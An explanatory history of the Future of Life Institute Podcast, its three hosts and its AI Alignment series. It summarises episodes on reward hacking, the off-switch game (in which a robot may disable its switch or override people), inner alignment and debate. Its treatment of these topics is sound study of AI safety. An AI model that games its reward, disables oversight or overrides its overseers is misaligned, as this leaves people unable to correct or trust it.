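# The Future of Life Institute Podcast, its hosts and its AI Alignment series

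## The podcast and its first host, Ariel Conn

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is an interview programme about technologies that could do harm on the largest scale. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which publishes it, is a nonprofit that Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded in 2014 and leads as president. In Apple Podcasts' *Future of Life Institute Podcast*, FLI lists its concerns as artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, and its work as grantmaking, educational outreach, and advocacy at the United Nations, in the US government and in the European Union.

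The terms "existential risk" and "AI alignment" recur throughout the archive. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Existential risk includes far more than AI, and the podcast also covered a much wider range of subjects in its early years.

The feed began on 22 December 2015 with a 12-minute conversation on how far the Paris climate agreement had succeeded. The guest was Seth Baum, who headed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Play Podcasts lists 269 episodes. Three people have hosted most of them.

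| Host | Period | Limited series in those years |
|---|---|---|
| Ariel Conn | 2016 to November 2019 | *Not Cool*, on climate change: 27 episodes, September to November 2019 |
| Lucas Perry | 2018 to 2022 | *AI Alignment Podcast*: 29 episodes, 2018 to 2020 |
| Gus Docker | Since about autumn 2022 | *Imagine A World*: 8 episodes, September to October 2023 |

The episode counts for the series come from the Future of Life Institute, which calls this kind of series a "sequence". Conn and Perry overlapped as hosts, since Perry's alignment series ran on the same feed as Conn's monthly show.

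### How Conn worked

Conn hosted the podcast alongside her main job as FLI's director of communications and outreach, and she also advised FLI on weapons policy. In *Ariel Conn*, FLI's profile of her in her own words, she says she got an English degree and worked in advertising and marketing for a few years, then got degrees in physics and geophysics and studied earthquakes for a couple of years. She complained that FLI covered too many issues for anyone to keep up with.

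The first two items in the feed don't name an interviewer. Conn's name first appears on 25 July 2016, in an episode where she and Baum, with help from Virginia Tech seismologist Martin Chapman, asked whether an earthquake could threaten all of humanity. The episode notes describe it as "just for fun". According to an FLI biography, also titled *Ariel Conn*, she ran media and outreach from 2015, so she may have recorded the two earlier interviews.

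After that the show came out about once a month. The feed gained 17 items in the 16 months to October 2017, mostly in the last days of a month, and at least eleven of them had two experts in the same conversation. In one, a lawyer and a philosopher discussed the law and ethics of AI, and in another, a psychologist and an MIT Media Lab researcher discussed machine morality. Conn was still pairing guests in 2019. She asked short questions, many of them requests for a definition.

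Conn and her colleagues also published the interviews as text. Tucker Davey edited several episodes. For Tegmark's appearance in 2017, Future of Life Institute's *Life 3.0* (2017) included the full audio, an abridged text version and a link to the complete transcript. The page for a 2016 episode on AI safety included the institute's glossary for newcomers.

### Near-term and long-term AI

That 2016 episode grew out of something that puzzled Conn while watching all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI. Researchers there kept insisting that only short-term problems deserved attention, yet their own work raised many questions about control, transparency and bias that would matter just as much for far more advanced systems. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn replied near the start of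 *Transcript* (2016) that overpopulation is a real problem, and asked why we shouldn't solve it now to avoid it later.

Baum interviewed Conn's guest, Dario Amodei, lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, who had just moved from Google Brain to OpenAI.

Amodei became interested in the subject through ordinary failures. Speech recognisers that worked well for unaccented American speakers worked terribly for speakers with accents, and a Google photo classifier had labelled people of color as gorillas. Machine-learning research on such failures was scattered, and the best-known warnings about AI, from writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, concerned machines smarter than people. Amodei and his co-authors wanted to work between these two areas, on systems that already existed or soon would.

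They started from the objective function, the formula that scores how well a learning system is doing. The formula may be wrong. It may be right but too expensive to consult, as when it depends on a person judging every action. Or the system may do damage while it is still learning. Five research problems follow, and Amodei illustrated each with a cleaning robot:

- Negative side effects: a robot that earns points only for moving a box across the room has no reason to spare the vase in its path.
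- Reward hacking: a robot that loses points for the dirt it can see may close its eyes, or shovel the mess into a closet.
- Scalable oversight: a robot that asks its owner about every object before throwing anything away is safe and useless, so it must learn from a few answers what the owner would want. Yesterday's concert ticket is rubbish, but tomorrow's is not.
- Safe exploration: a robot trying out cleaning methods may stick a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
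- Robustness to distributional shift: a robot that learned its trade on factory floors may bring the same harsh chemicals into an office. It ought at least to notice that the office is unfamiliar and be careful.

Amodei thought Bostrom's scenarios were largely these same problems in a system more powerful than humans. He disagreed with people who worried about such systems over tactics. He wanted to work on problems he could test, because a test shows which part of a feared failure really happens. This approach assumes that the failures of weak systems resemble those of strong ones, which Amodei presented as a hope.

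Baum also pressed Amodei on indifference to social impact, recalling that fellow engineers used to listen politely to talk of it and then tell him to get back to work. Amodei did not mind if much of the field left safety to others, as long as enough people worked on it. He expected that they would, because researchers usually move towards interesting results. Baum was less sure that researchers end up where the need is greatest.

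The five names are still in use, and the problems remain open. Amodei's next work related to scalable oversight. 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) refers listeners to the FLI interview and to a new paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and others, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. In the paper's method, people compare pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, a model learns to predict which clip they would prefer, and that prediction serves as the reward. Later versions of this method became a standard step in training chatbots. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and Podchaser's *Future of Life Institute* lists him as its chief executive. He returned to the podcast in March 2022, with Perry as host.

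In January 2017 Conn turned to what AI could already do, inviting Richard Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects, and Ian Goodfellow, a research scientist at OpenAI, to review the previous year. They spent most of the 54-minute episode explaining how the technology works. In Conn's *Transcript* (2017) Goodfellow compares training a neural network to walking down into a valley, where lower ground means better performance. Gradient descent is the rule of always stepping in the steepest downhill direction. Backpropagation uses calculus to find that direction when many connections have to change at once. Both methods existed in the 1980s, but enough computing power and data became available only decades later. In 2012 a team from Toronto used them to win the ImageNet object-recognition contest with half the error rate of the runner-up.

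The big event of 2016 was AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A Go player has hundreds of possible moves each turn, against perhaps thirty in chess, so no computer can search every possible game. Mallah explained that AlphaGo instead uses one network to propose moves worth considering, another to estimate the chance of winning from a given position, and a partly random search that follows some thousands of paths. Goodfellow thought the practice games AlphaGo played against itself were the important part. The exciting results between 2012 and 2015 had come from networks that copied human answers, whereas AlphaGo had surpassed its human examples. Goodfellow's invention, the generative adversarial network, relies on a similar contest between a network that makes images and another that tries to tell them from real ones.

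Conn and her guests discussed safety late in the conversation. Goodfellow described experiments in fooling AI systems with physical objects, such as oddly coloured glasses that defeat face recognition. He thought these experiments were a concrete way to approach the hard problems of controlling AI. When Conn asked about worries, Goodfellow named lost jobs and the concentration of wealth. Mallah was uneasy about how fast systems were becoming general. He asked when developers should have to apply all of the 200 or so safety techniques that he and others could list, though he did not think that point had come. Conn then moved on because she wanted to end on a positive note. She held the same kind of review a year later, with Mallah and Chelsea Finn of the University of California, Berkeley.

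In August 2017 Conn interviewed Tegmark, her own institute's president, about his new book, *Life 3.0*. The questions in Davey's *Transcript* (2017) are friendly, but she returned to her puzzle from the year before and asked why he covered both near-term and long-term risks. He answered that people who can't build a laptop that does what its owner wants have no hope of building a trustworthy superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Near-term work, he added, would also train researchers for the harder problems. Amodei had reached much the same position from the engineering side.

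Tegmark argued that people have learned to manage technology through mistakes, inventing the fire extinguisher after fire and the seatbelt after the car. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and superhuman AI, he said, the first mistake may be the last, so wisdom has to grow ahead of the technology. He split alignment into three tasks: getting a machine to learn human goals, to adopt them, and to keep them as it grows smarter. Children do the first two imperfectly, and their goals change as they grow up, as when they lose interest in Lego. He did not want to leave it to "tech nerds like myself" to decide whose goals the machine should have.

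Conn asked why anyone should care about outcomes with low probabilities. Tegmark disputed that the probability of human-level AI was low, but said that even a 1 percent chance would justify acting, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that. The comparison works while the premium is small, as spending on AI safety certainly was in 2017. His aircraft example was less convincing. He said a few lines of code could stop an autopilot from flying into a building or a mountain, and that such "baby ethics" would be a start towards machines that learn human values. But an autopilot does not learn human values by following a fixed altitude rule, and Amodei's vase shows how quickly a list of such rules becomes inadequate.

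### China and the "arms race"

By 2019 the American press often referred to an AI arms race between the United States and China. Conn invited Helen Toner and Elsa Kania, who both worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and thought the phrase misleading. CNAS's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative* (2019) dates the episode to 30 August. By coincidence, Perry had released an interview on Chinese AI two weeks before.

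In the Future of Life Institute's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, Kania objected that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a single weapon, and that its economic and social effects may outweigh the military ones in the near term. When people asked her who was winning, as they often did, she asked what winning would mean and who the contestants were, given how closely American and Chinese companies and researchers were entangled. She did not deny the rivalry. Both countries were developing autonomous weapons, which worried her, and she called China an AI powerhouse, though not yet a superpower.

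Toner described how the American and Chinese governments had alarmed each other. The Obama administration published its AI plans in 2016, and China, partly in response, produced a national strategy in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Washington then became alarmed because China had a strategy and the United States, under a new president, seemed to have none. Toner found this "a little bit farcical".

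Conn also raised the common fear that China's large population and loose privacy rules give it a decisive advantage in data. Toner replied that the data sat in separate silos inside companies such as Tencent, and that American firms had users all over the world. She added that records from the shopping site Taobao help predict purchases there but are no use for analysing aerial images. Some systems need no collected data, such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from games against itself. Western countries could therefore keep strict privacy laws and still compete. Both guests thought talent mattered more than data, and worried that the United States was becoming worse at attracting it.

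Conn began by saying that the new Beijing AI Principles seemed among the strongest she had seen. Kania replied that the principles had no means of enforcement, and that the Chinese government was using facial recognition against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

Toner later served on OpenAI's board, as ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* mentions, and now runs CSET. The race language has persisted despite her objections. CSET's *Will the U.S. LOSE the AI Race to China?* (2025) announces an interview in which Toner was still explaining what "winning" in AI would mean.

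### *Not Cool*

Conn's largest project for the podcast was a climate series, separate from her usual monthly slot. She recalls in Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Epilogue* (2019) that climate news had begun to overwhelm her in spring 2019. The UN's climate panel was calling for massive changes by 2030 to keep warming under 1.5 degrees Celsius, and every new study looked worse than the last. She planned to interview five or six scientists in May and perhaps June, and to release an episode a week for part of the summer. She ended up interviewing 31 experts for 26 episodes, which came out about twice a week from 3 September to 26 November. FLI counts 27 episodes, while the feed has 28 items because it includes a prologue and an epilogue.

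The Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Prologue* (2019) gives a second motive. Unlike with AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons, people can start to address climate change without a science degree or high office, by cutting their own carbon footprint. But the solutions, at least as the press reported them, remained "vague and elusive".

The format changed to suit the subject. Most episodes had a single guest and lasted between 25 and 50 minutes. Episodes could also build on one another. Conn opened the eleventh, on weather disasters that strike in combination, by returning to the previous guest's comments on extreme events.

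She began with misinformation, which she discussed with the psychologist John Cook. She then covered the physics with Joanna Haigh of Imperial College London and tipping points with Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter. Play Podcasts next lists the mayor of Boulder, Colorado, on local policy, and Lindsay Getschel, who had briefed the UN Security Council on climate and security. Later guests covered malnutrition, carbon finance, deforestation, ocean acidification and armed conflict. Ilissa Ocko of the Environmental Defense Fund discussed methane, black carbon and the other pollutants that cause roughly half of warming but get far less attention than carbon dioxide. Deborah Lawrence of the University of Virginia explained why the popular belief that the Amazon is the lungs of the planet is wrong. In the final episode, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes discussed why people should trust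 experts like the earlier guests.

The podcast also covered FLI's other subjects. Two episodes featured six of the 22 researchers who wrote a report on what machine learning could do about climate change, from running electricity grids to predicting the climate. Another was with Brian Toon, one of the five scientists who first described nuclear winter, the severe global cooling that would probably follow a large nuclear war. Toon had already talked to Conn about nuclear winter in 2016 and about climate change in 2017.

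Conn's prologue had been about lifestyle changes, but by the epilogue her main conclusion was that alternatives to most fossil-fuel technologies already exist and that political will is missing. Construction and flying were among the problems still unsolved. She also made personal commitments, including eating less meat and moving her money out of a credit union that supported fossil fuels. But she pointed out that her wind-powered electricity and recycling collection were available only because her utility and her town had chosen to provide them. Her guests may have influenced this change in emphasis. Mario Molina of the advocacy group Protect Our Winters, for example, had argued for holding corporations responsible before individuals.

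The feed gained at least 47 items between April and December 2019, according to the listings on Play Podcasts and PodM8, and 28 of them were part of *Not Cool*. No earlier year had come close to that total, and 2020 had about half as many.

The epilogue, dated 27 November 2019, seems to have been Conn's last episode as host, and she left FLI the same year. She had told listeners she would keep exploring the climate crisis, "though likely in other formats". According to GESDA's *Ariel Conn*, she has since led a research group on autonomy and AI in defence systems at the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE.

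## Lucas Perry and the AI Alignment Podcast

Lucas Perry, who worked on AI and nuclear risk at FLI, had been running a separate series in the same feed for more than a year and a half by the time Conn left. He opened the series, the AI Alignment Podcast (labelled AIAP in the feed), with Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). The institute's page is dated 4 April, but Metacast's listing of the same title (2018) gives the release date as 25 April.

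Perry introduced alignment as a problem for many disciplines and promised guests from machine learning, governance, ethics, philosophy and psychology. He also treated the meaning of "value-aligned" as an open question that the conversations should help answer. Three of the first seven episodes were about moral philosophy: the role of metaethics in alignment, how to proceed under moral uncertainty, and whether there are moral facts. Another was about cyber security.

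Most of the 29 episodes had one guest and focused on that guest's recent papers. Perry read the papers beforehand, let the guest talk for minutes at a time, and interrupted to ask for a definition whenever the guest used a technical term. The conversations usually lasted between one and two hours, about twice as long as most of Conn's. FLI published full transcripts with links to the papers, so listeners could also use an episode as a reading guide.

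### The first episode and the off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a fifth-year doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, who had started out in robotics. His adviser, Stuart Russell, came back from a sabbatical talking about misaligned AI, and Hadfield-Menell soon made it his main subject. He told Perry that the standard mathematics of AI takes a system's objective as given. He thought this was a reasonable way to make progress, but that it had kept the field from seeing how hard it is to get the objective right.

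In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and the system looks for behaviour that earns it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead observes behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. Perry suggested that this was an empirical way of finding out what people value. Hadfield-Menell described it more modestly as a way of modelling behaviour that assumes the agent has a goal, and said this assumption helps the model's predictions carry over to new situations.

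Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues developed a cooperative version of the method, in which a person and a robot play a game. Both are scored by the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a range of guesses about the reward and revises them as the person acts. The person has a reason to teach the robot, and Hadfield-Menell said that modelling this could make learning much faster.

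*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to a machine that someone may want to turn off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide. Suppose the robot assigns a 0.6 probability to its plan being worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 probability to its being worth -10.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Average value |
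|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | -10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The human in this example knows what the plan is worth and stops it only if it is bad. Deferring therefore beats acting by 4, which is the expected harm that the human prevents (0.4 × 10). It beats switching off by 6, the expected benefit that the human lets through (0.6 × 10). The general theorem has the same form. If U is the value of the plan, the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the smaller of these two quantities:

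- E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0)
- E[-U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)

Neither can be negative, so with such a human the robot never gains by disabling the switch. If it thinks the plan could be either good or bad, it strictly prefers to defer.

All of this assumes that the human judges correctly, which Hadfield-Menell told Perry was not a fair assumption about real people. In the table's example, if the human makes the wrong call with probability e, deferring is worth 6 - 10e, which is better than acting only while e is below 0.4. If the robot learns more and becomes 95 percent sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 - 10e, so a human who errs more than 5 percent of the time is no longer worth consulting. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors used a model more favorable to the human, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, but found the same trade-off. They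 gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

A system that keeps learning about people will probably lose its reason to defer to them, which makes the theorem less comforting than it first seems. Hadfield-Menell made this point and described a follow-up paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?*, led by Smitha Milli. In that paper, robots that always obeyed achieved less in theory than robots that sometimes overrode people. But a robot that wrongly assumed people cared about only a few things became overconfident and disobeyed too often. Since designers can rarely list everything people care about, Hadfield-Menell took this as an argument for obedience in practice.

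Too much deference also causes problems. His examples were Clippy, the paperclip assistant in Microsoft Word that kept offering help nobody wanted, and Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users of the forum 4chan deliberately radicalised. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives a formal version of the Clippy problem, in which a robot that is too uncertain always asks and so is of little use.

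Researchers are still working on the game. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends information about their preferences and the robot estimates the rest with a machine-learning model. The original theorem still holds if the human is fully rational. When the human's rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone, but not sufficient.

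Perry was most persistent about ethics. He pointed out that people once accepted slavery and now accept factory farming, so a machine that followed present morality might amplify present wrongs. Hadfield-Menell preferred systems that keep responding to what communities think over systems with a fixed set of values. Perry then asked where metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, would come into a machine that learns from behaviour. Hadfield-Menell expected it to come in indirectly, much as children get their moral ideas from their parents. He was wary of trying to surpass human morality, because he suspected he would only be programming in his own. But he acknowledged that a machine with ordinary morals and far more information might do better than Perry feared.

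They also disagreed about how to combine the preferences of billions of people. Perry said that somebody would have to choose a method. Hadfield-Menell asked whether any one agent had chosen the method that societies use now, and Perry agreed that it had evolved. Hadfield-Menell suggested giving every person equal effort from the machine and letting artificial advocates argue it out, as in a court. But equal effort for each person is already a method, which supports Perry's claim that somebody would have to choose one.

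It was also not obvious what an aligned system would look like. Hadfield-Menell described a chess program that suggests a bad move nine times out of ten. He said most people would call it unaligned with its user. But when he first explained that the program searches for a win and lacks computing power, people almost always called it aligned but stupid.

Hadfield-Menell returned in January 2019, in an interview that Perry recorded at an FLI conference in Puerto Rico. In Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Beneficial AGI 2019)* (2019), he presented the cooperative game as a new definition of success for AI that judges the person and the machine together. Perry objected that human preferences aren't static. Hadfield-Menell agreed, but defended assuming that they are because it gave him a problem he could make progress on. Perry compared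 the change of view to Buddhist meditation, in which a person stops identifying with a problem and notices the process they are part of.

### Rohin Shah's map of the field

Rohin Shah, another Berkeley doctoral student, wrote a weekly newsletter summarising alignment research. He first appeared in December 2018, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, to discuss the limits of inverse reinforcement learning, the method covered in the first episode. In April 2019 Perry gave him two episodes to describe the whole field. In *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*, Shah warned that he would get some organisations wrong, and sorted the work mainly by approach.

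| Approach | Main idea | Shah's reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded agency (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI) | Develop a theory of agents that are part of the world they act in | Nobody can yet explain how the theory would make a real system safe |
| Learning what people want (Berkeley, OpenAI, DeepMind) | Infer goals from demonstrations, comparisons and other behaviour | People have no consistent set of goals to infer |
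| Iterated amplification and debate | Break hard questions into pieces that a person can judge | Cheaper, less safe systems may win |
| Limits on AI | Confine the system, or penalise it for large effects | The limits may also prevent useful work |
| Robustness and interpretability | Look for rare failures, and for the reasons behind decisions | These mostly support other approaches |
| Comprehensive AI services (Eric Drexler) | Use many narrow services instead of one general agent | General agents may be more efficient and come anyway |

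Shah was most excited about corrigibility, which he defined as trying to help the overseer. A corrigible assistant may buy apples for someone who wanted oranges, but only because it misunderstood. This is similar to Hadfield-Menell's chess program, which had the right aim but poor results. Shah thought corrigibility was achievable and would probably be enough to avoid disaster, though he was unsure which research would produce it.

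In *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, Shah described another way to keep an AI from disabling its off switch. Alex Turner had proposed penalising an AI for any large change in its ability to achieve a wide range of goals, including an increase. An AI that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so it receives a heavy penalty. Turner's method does not depend on good human judgment, but it also penalises an AI for gaining resources. Shah doubted that an AI under this penalty could do many of the things people want from it, and noted that Turner disagreed.

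Shah also warned about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. If engineers repeatedly use an interpretability tool to find faults in a model and then fix them, after ten or twenty rounds they may have trained a model whose remaining faults are the ones the tool can't detect.

Shah disagreed with Drexler about efficiency. Drexler expected AI to develop as a collection of bounded services, some of which would automate AI research itself, and saw little economic reason to build a single general agent. Shah agreed that services would probably come first, but he noted that in speech recognition and image classification, single networks trained on the whole task had outperformed earlier systems built from separate modules. According to Shah, Drexler replied that this applies to narrow tasks and matters less for broad ones.

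At the end Shah called himself "pretty optimistic", mainly because he expected people to take the problem seriously and coordinate. He added that he was optimistic by the field's standards but probably pessimistic by the average person's. He returned in April 2020 with the researcher Buck Shlegeris for an update that ran 2 hours and 21 minutes and also covered the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe.

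### Debate and inner alignment

Geoffrey Irving of OpenAI had explained one of these approaches, debate, a month before Shah's overview. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he observes that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. He is bad at gymnastics, for example, but can tell when someone has done a graceful flip. Some answers look good but have a hidden flaw, so a second AI gets a reward for pointing it out. The first AI can reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches a claim that a human judge can check.

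He described a trial debate about whether quantum computers can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to verify. Both debaters knew quantum computing, but the judge did not. A debater who gives a false definition loses as soon as the opponent points to Wikipedia. A debater who claims that a suitable algorithm exists has to name it, and the argument then narrows to the algorithm's details, perhaps to a line of algebra.

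Irving, Christiano and Amodei had tested the idea with images of handwritten digits in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The judge was a weak classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two AI debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one chosen in advance. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. The test favored the honest debater more than a spoken debate would, because a debater could choose which pixel to show but could not fake one.

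The method depends on the paper's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving also expected that anyone with a better way of deciding something could explain the reasons, so nobody would have to trust a smarter machine without an explanation. If some good judgments can't be broken down into steps that a person can follow, debate will miss them.

Perry doubted that language technology was ready for real debates. Irving answered that researchers could use human debaters for now, or train machines on very short exchanges, with one machine giving an answer and the other pointing to its weakest phrase. Language models soon made Perry's doubt obsolete, and by July 2022 Irving was discussing how to get them to debate usefully on AXRP (2022), Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk research. In a later talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman said his group's main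 agenda was debate between AIs with a human moderator, and credited the 2018 paper.

Debate came up again in July 2020, when Evan Hubinger of MIRI discussed inner alignment, a problem that most earlier guests had left in the background. Outer alignment means that the training objective captures what people want, while inner alignment means that the trained model pursues that objective. Training selects for good scores, and a model with a different aim can also score well until circumstances change. Even a perfect solution to the problem in Perry's first episode would therefore leave inner alignment unsolved.

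Hubinger assessed three proposals, which were debate, imitative amplification and microscope AI. In imitative amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help. In microscope AI, people study a trained model to learn what it knows instead of letting it act. For each proposal, he asked whether it would achieve both kinds of alignment, whether it was affordable to train, and whether the result would perform as well as its rivals.

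### Preferences, consciousness and the end of the series

Stuart Armstrong's proposal was more ambitious than the cooperative game. According to Play Podcasts, the September 2019 episode was about combining a person's preferences into a utility function, a single scale that ranks every outcome. Armstrong's system would start from partial preferences, the limited comparisons people make in particular situations, and extend and merge them. The AI would do most of this, but its designers would have to supply the right assumptions and the rules for merging.

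Armstrong thought that human values are changeable, contradictory and easy to manipulate, but that the greatest difficulty is that they are underdefined. On many questions a person has no settled preference, so the procedure has to create one. This makes it hard to say what would count as a correct result, and Perry asked whether anyone could check it. Shah had also pointed out in his overview that even with a good utility function, nobody knows how to build a system that reliably maximises it.

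In May 2019 Perry had moved further from computer science when he interviewed Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute. They argued that consciousness is real and that science can describe it mathematically. Their best-known hypothesis, the symmetry theory of valence, links how pleasant an experience is to the symmetry of the mathematical object that represents it. If they were right, an AI might be able to measure part of what matters morally instead of inferring it from people's choices. But this also assumes that people should want machines to promote good experience, which a measurement can't establish. Perry did not treat the view as settled and gave time to sceptics' arguments that consciousness is an illusion.

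Gómez Emilsson returned in January 2020 with the philosopher David Pearce to discuss personal identity. They began with Derek Parfit's thought experiment about a teleporter that destroys a traveller on Earth and builds an exact copy on Mars, then considered what uploading or copying minds would mean for alignment.

The series also had guests closer to the mainstream. In December 2019, Jan Leike of DeepMind explained his move from theory to experiments, and in June 2020 Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell discussed whether superintelligence threatens humanity. That September, Iason Gabriel of DeepMind asked how to choose values for AI when people disagree about morality, a more political version of Perry's earlier question to Hadfield-Menell. Andrew Critch's episode on 16 September seems to have been the last under the series' name. Critch thought the most likely source of existential risk was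 competition among many AI systems and their owners, because companies have commercial reasons to make their own products obey but not to prevent the harm they do together.

### Perry on the main show

Perry had begun hosting the main show in December 2019, straight after *Not Cool*. His first guest was Stefan Schubert, a researcher at Oxford who studied how people judge human extinction. In the last episode of the year, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Max Tegmark discussed whether morality needs a science of consciousness, and how AI and personal data could be used to manipulate people.

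*Explore every episode of the podcast Future of Life Institute Podcast* shows the range of Perry's interests. In 2020 he interviewed Toby Ord about existential risk, George Church about synthetic biology, and Sean Carroll about the history of ideas. An episode with Pearce and the music producer Sam Barker came with a 43-minute mix. Perry also spoke to Stephen Batchelor, a former Buddhist monk, about awakening and extinction risk. In February 2021 he released a conversation with the psychologist John Prendergast on non-dual awareness, a state without the usual sense of a separate self. According to the notes, this was a special release rather than an FLI Podcast episode, on a direction Perry felt was important for alignment.

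Jaan Tallinn, an investor and co-founder of FLI, appeared on the podcast in April 2021. He described the adoption of AI as people delegating more and more decisions to machines. He also explained why he did not consider nuclear war an existential risk, although nuclear weapons are one of FLI's main concerns. Perry's priorities were closer to the institute's. In a January 2021 episode with FLI staff, he had called for more global cooperation and for new institutions to reduce existential risk.

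By his fourth appearance, *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, Shah was discussing large language models and the work of DeepMind's safety team. In March 2022 Perry interviewed Dario and Daniela Amodei about Anthropic, which they had co-founded. Dario had previously been a guest in 2016.

Published reactions to Perry's work were mostly short. *Rohin Shah Featured on AI Alignment Podcast* (2018), from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Shah worked, announced his first appearance but credited the podcast to the Future of Humanity Institute, a different organisation in Oxford. When the Harari episode was new, The Irish Times recommended the podcast to people who enjoy "geeking out" about AI and praised its interviewees. The listener reviews in the Future of Life Institute's *Latest Episodes* are warmer, and several praise Perry by name, but FLI chose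 which reviews to include.

A better sign of the series' value is that researchers kept returning and its subjects stayed relevant. In 2021, Filan interviewed Hadfield-Menell on AXRP and asked him about three of the four papers Hadfield-Menell had discussed with Perry in 2018.

Perry stopped hosting at some point between the Amodei interview in March 2022 and about autumn of that year, when Gus Docker took over.

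## Gus Docker's years as host

FLI released no episodes for seven months after Perry's interview with the Amodeis. Gus Docker introduced himself as the new host at the start of the next episode, *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, released on 6 October 2022.

Docker studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen. According to Future of Life Institute's *Gus Docker*, he is active in Effective Altruism Denmark, part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Future of Life Institute's *About* lists him as the podcast's host and director.

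Before that he hosted the Utilitarian Podcast, where his interviewing style was already recognisable. He likes to grant a guest's main claim and then ask about its consequences. When the economist Bryan Caplan argued that open borders would roughly double the world's output, Docker assumed he was right and asked why he didn't campaign for something achievable, such as 25 percent more skilled immigration to the United States. Caplan admitted that big ideas interested him more. Docker also asks for numbers, and Caplan said his preferred policies could make the average person in 2100 five times richer than on the current trend.

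Docker gave his own views in January 2024 as a guest on the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*. He took the risk from AI seriously but was excited about the future, which he thought was as hard to picture now as the present would have been in the Stone Age. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, he hopes for technologies that let people explore new kinds of experience and consciousness. He also expects mental health to improve greatly, with people able to manage their well-being easily and be happier and more productive. Beatrice Erkers, one of that show's two hosts, was later a guest on Docker's podcast.

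Docker's first FLI interview was with Reiner, a former White House and Pentagon official, about the systems that carry a leader's orders to nuclear forces. Docker suggested that when one country modernises these systems, its rivals have to do the same, even if nobody wants to escalate. Reiner agreed, but argued that reliable systems also make countries safer, because a government that trusts its controls needs fewer warheads. Docker asked whether more communication between nuclear states is always good. Reiner thought it was, though leaders have sometimes used hotlines to manipulate each other, and China often doesn't answer. Existing hotlines connect only two countries at a time. Reiner's institute was designing a simple text device that would connect the leaders of all the nuclear powers.

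### How the format changed

Docker released an episode every Thursday for his first 30 weeks, according to the dates on Play Podcasts. These 30 episodes had only 14 guests, ten of whom appeared in at least two, since Docker usually split a long conversation over two or three weeks. Most parts lasted between 40 and 65 minutes, much shorter than Perry's interviews. Some guests finished with a "lightning round" of quick questions on subjects from aliens to education.

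By 2025 nearly every guest had a single episode, often longer than an hour. Early titles give the guest and the subject, as in "Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence". Later titles are claims or questions, as in "We're Not Ready for AGI (with Will MacAskill)". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The later style gives listeners more information about the argument, but it also presents disputed opinions as settled.

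Episodes now open with a short preview, and the notes credit an outside producer, aipodcast.ing. FLI also republishes interviews from *The Cognitive Revolution*, Nathan Labenz's podcast about AI. It republished interviews with Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI in October 2025 and Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS in February 2026.

On the podcast's front page, the Future of Life Institute promises a conversation "each week", but Play Podcasts counted 15 episodes in 2026 by 13 June, or about two every three weeks. Docker's interviews came out less often than that, because the 15 included the Kidd interview and a nearly three-hour episode credited to FLI's Emilia Javorsky alone.

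FLI doesn't publish audience figures with the episodes. One platform, Zencastr, showed 4,500 plays for the episode *Why the AI Race Ends in Disaster (with Daniel Kokotajlo)* three weeks after its release in July 2025.

### Ajeya Cotra on forecasting

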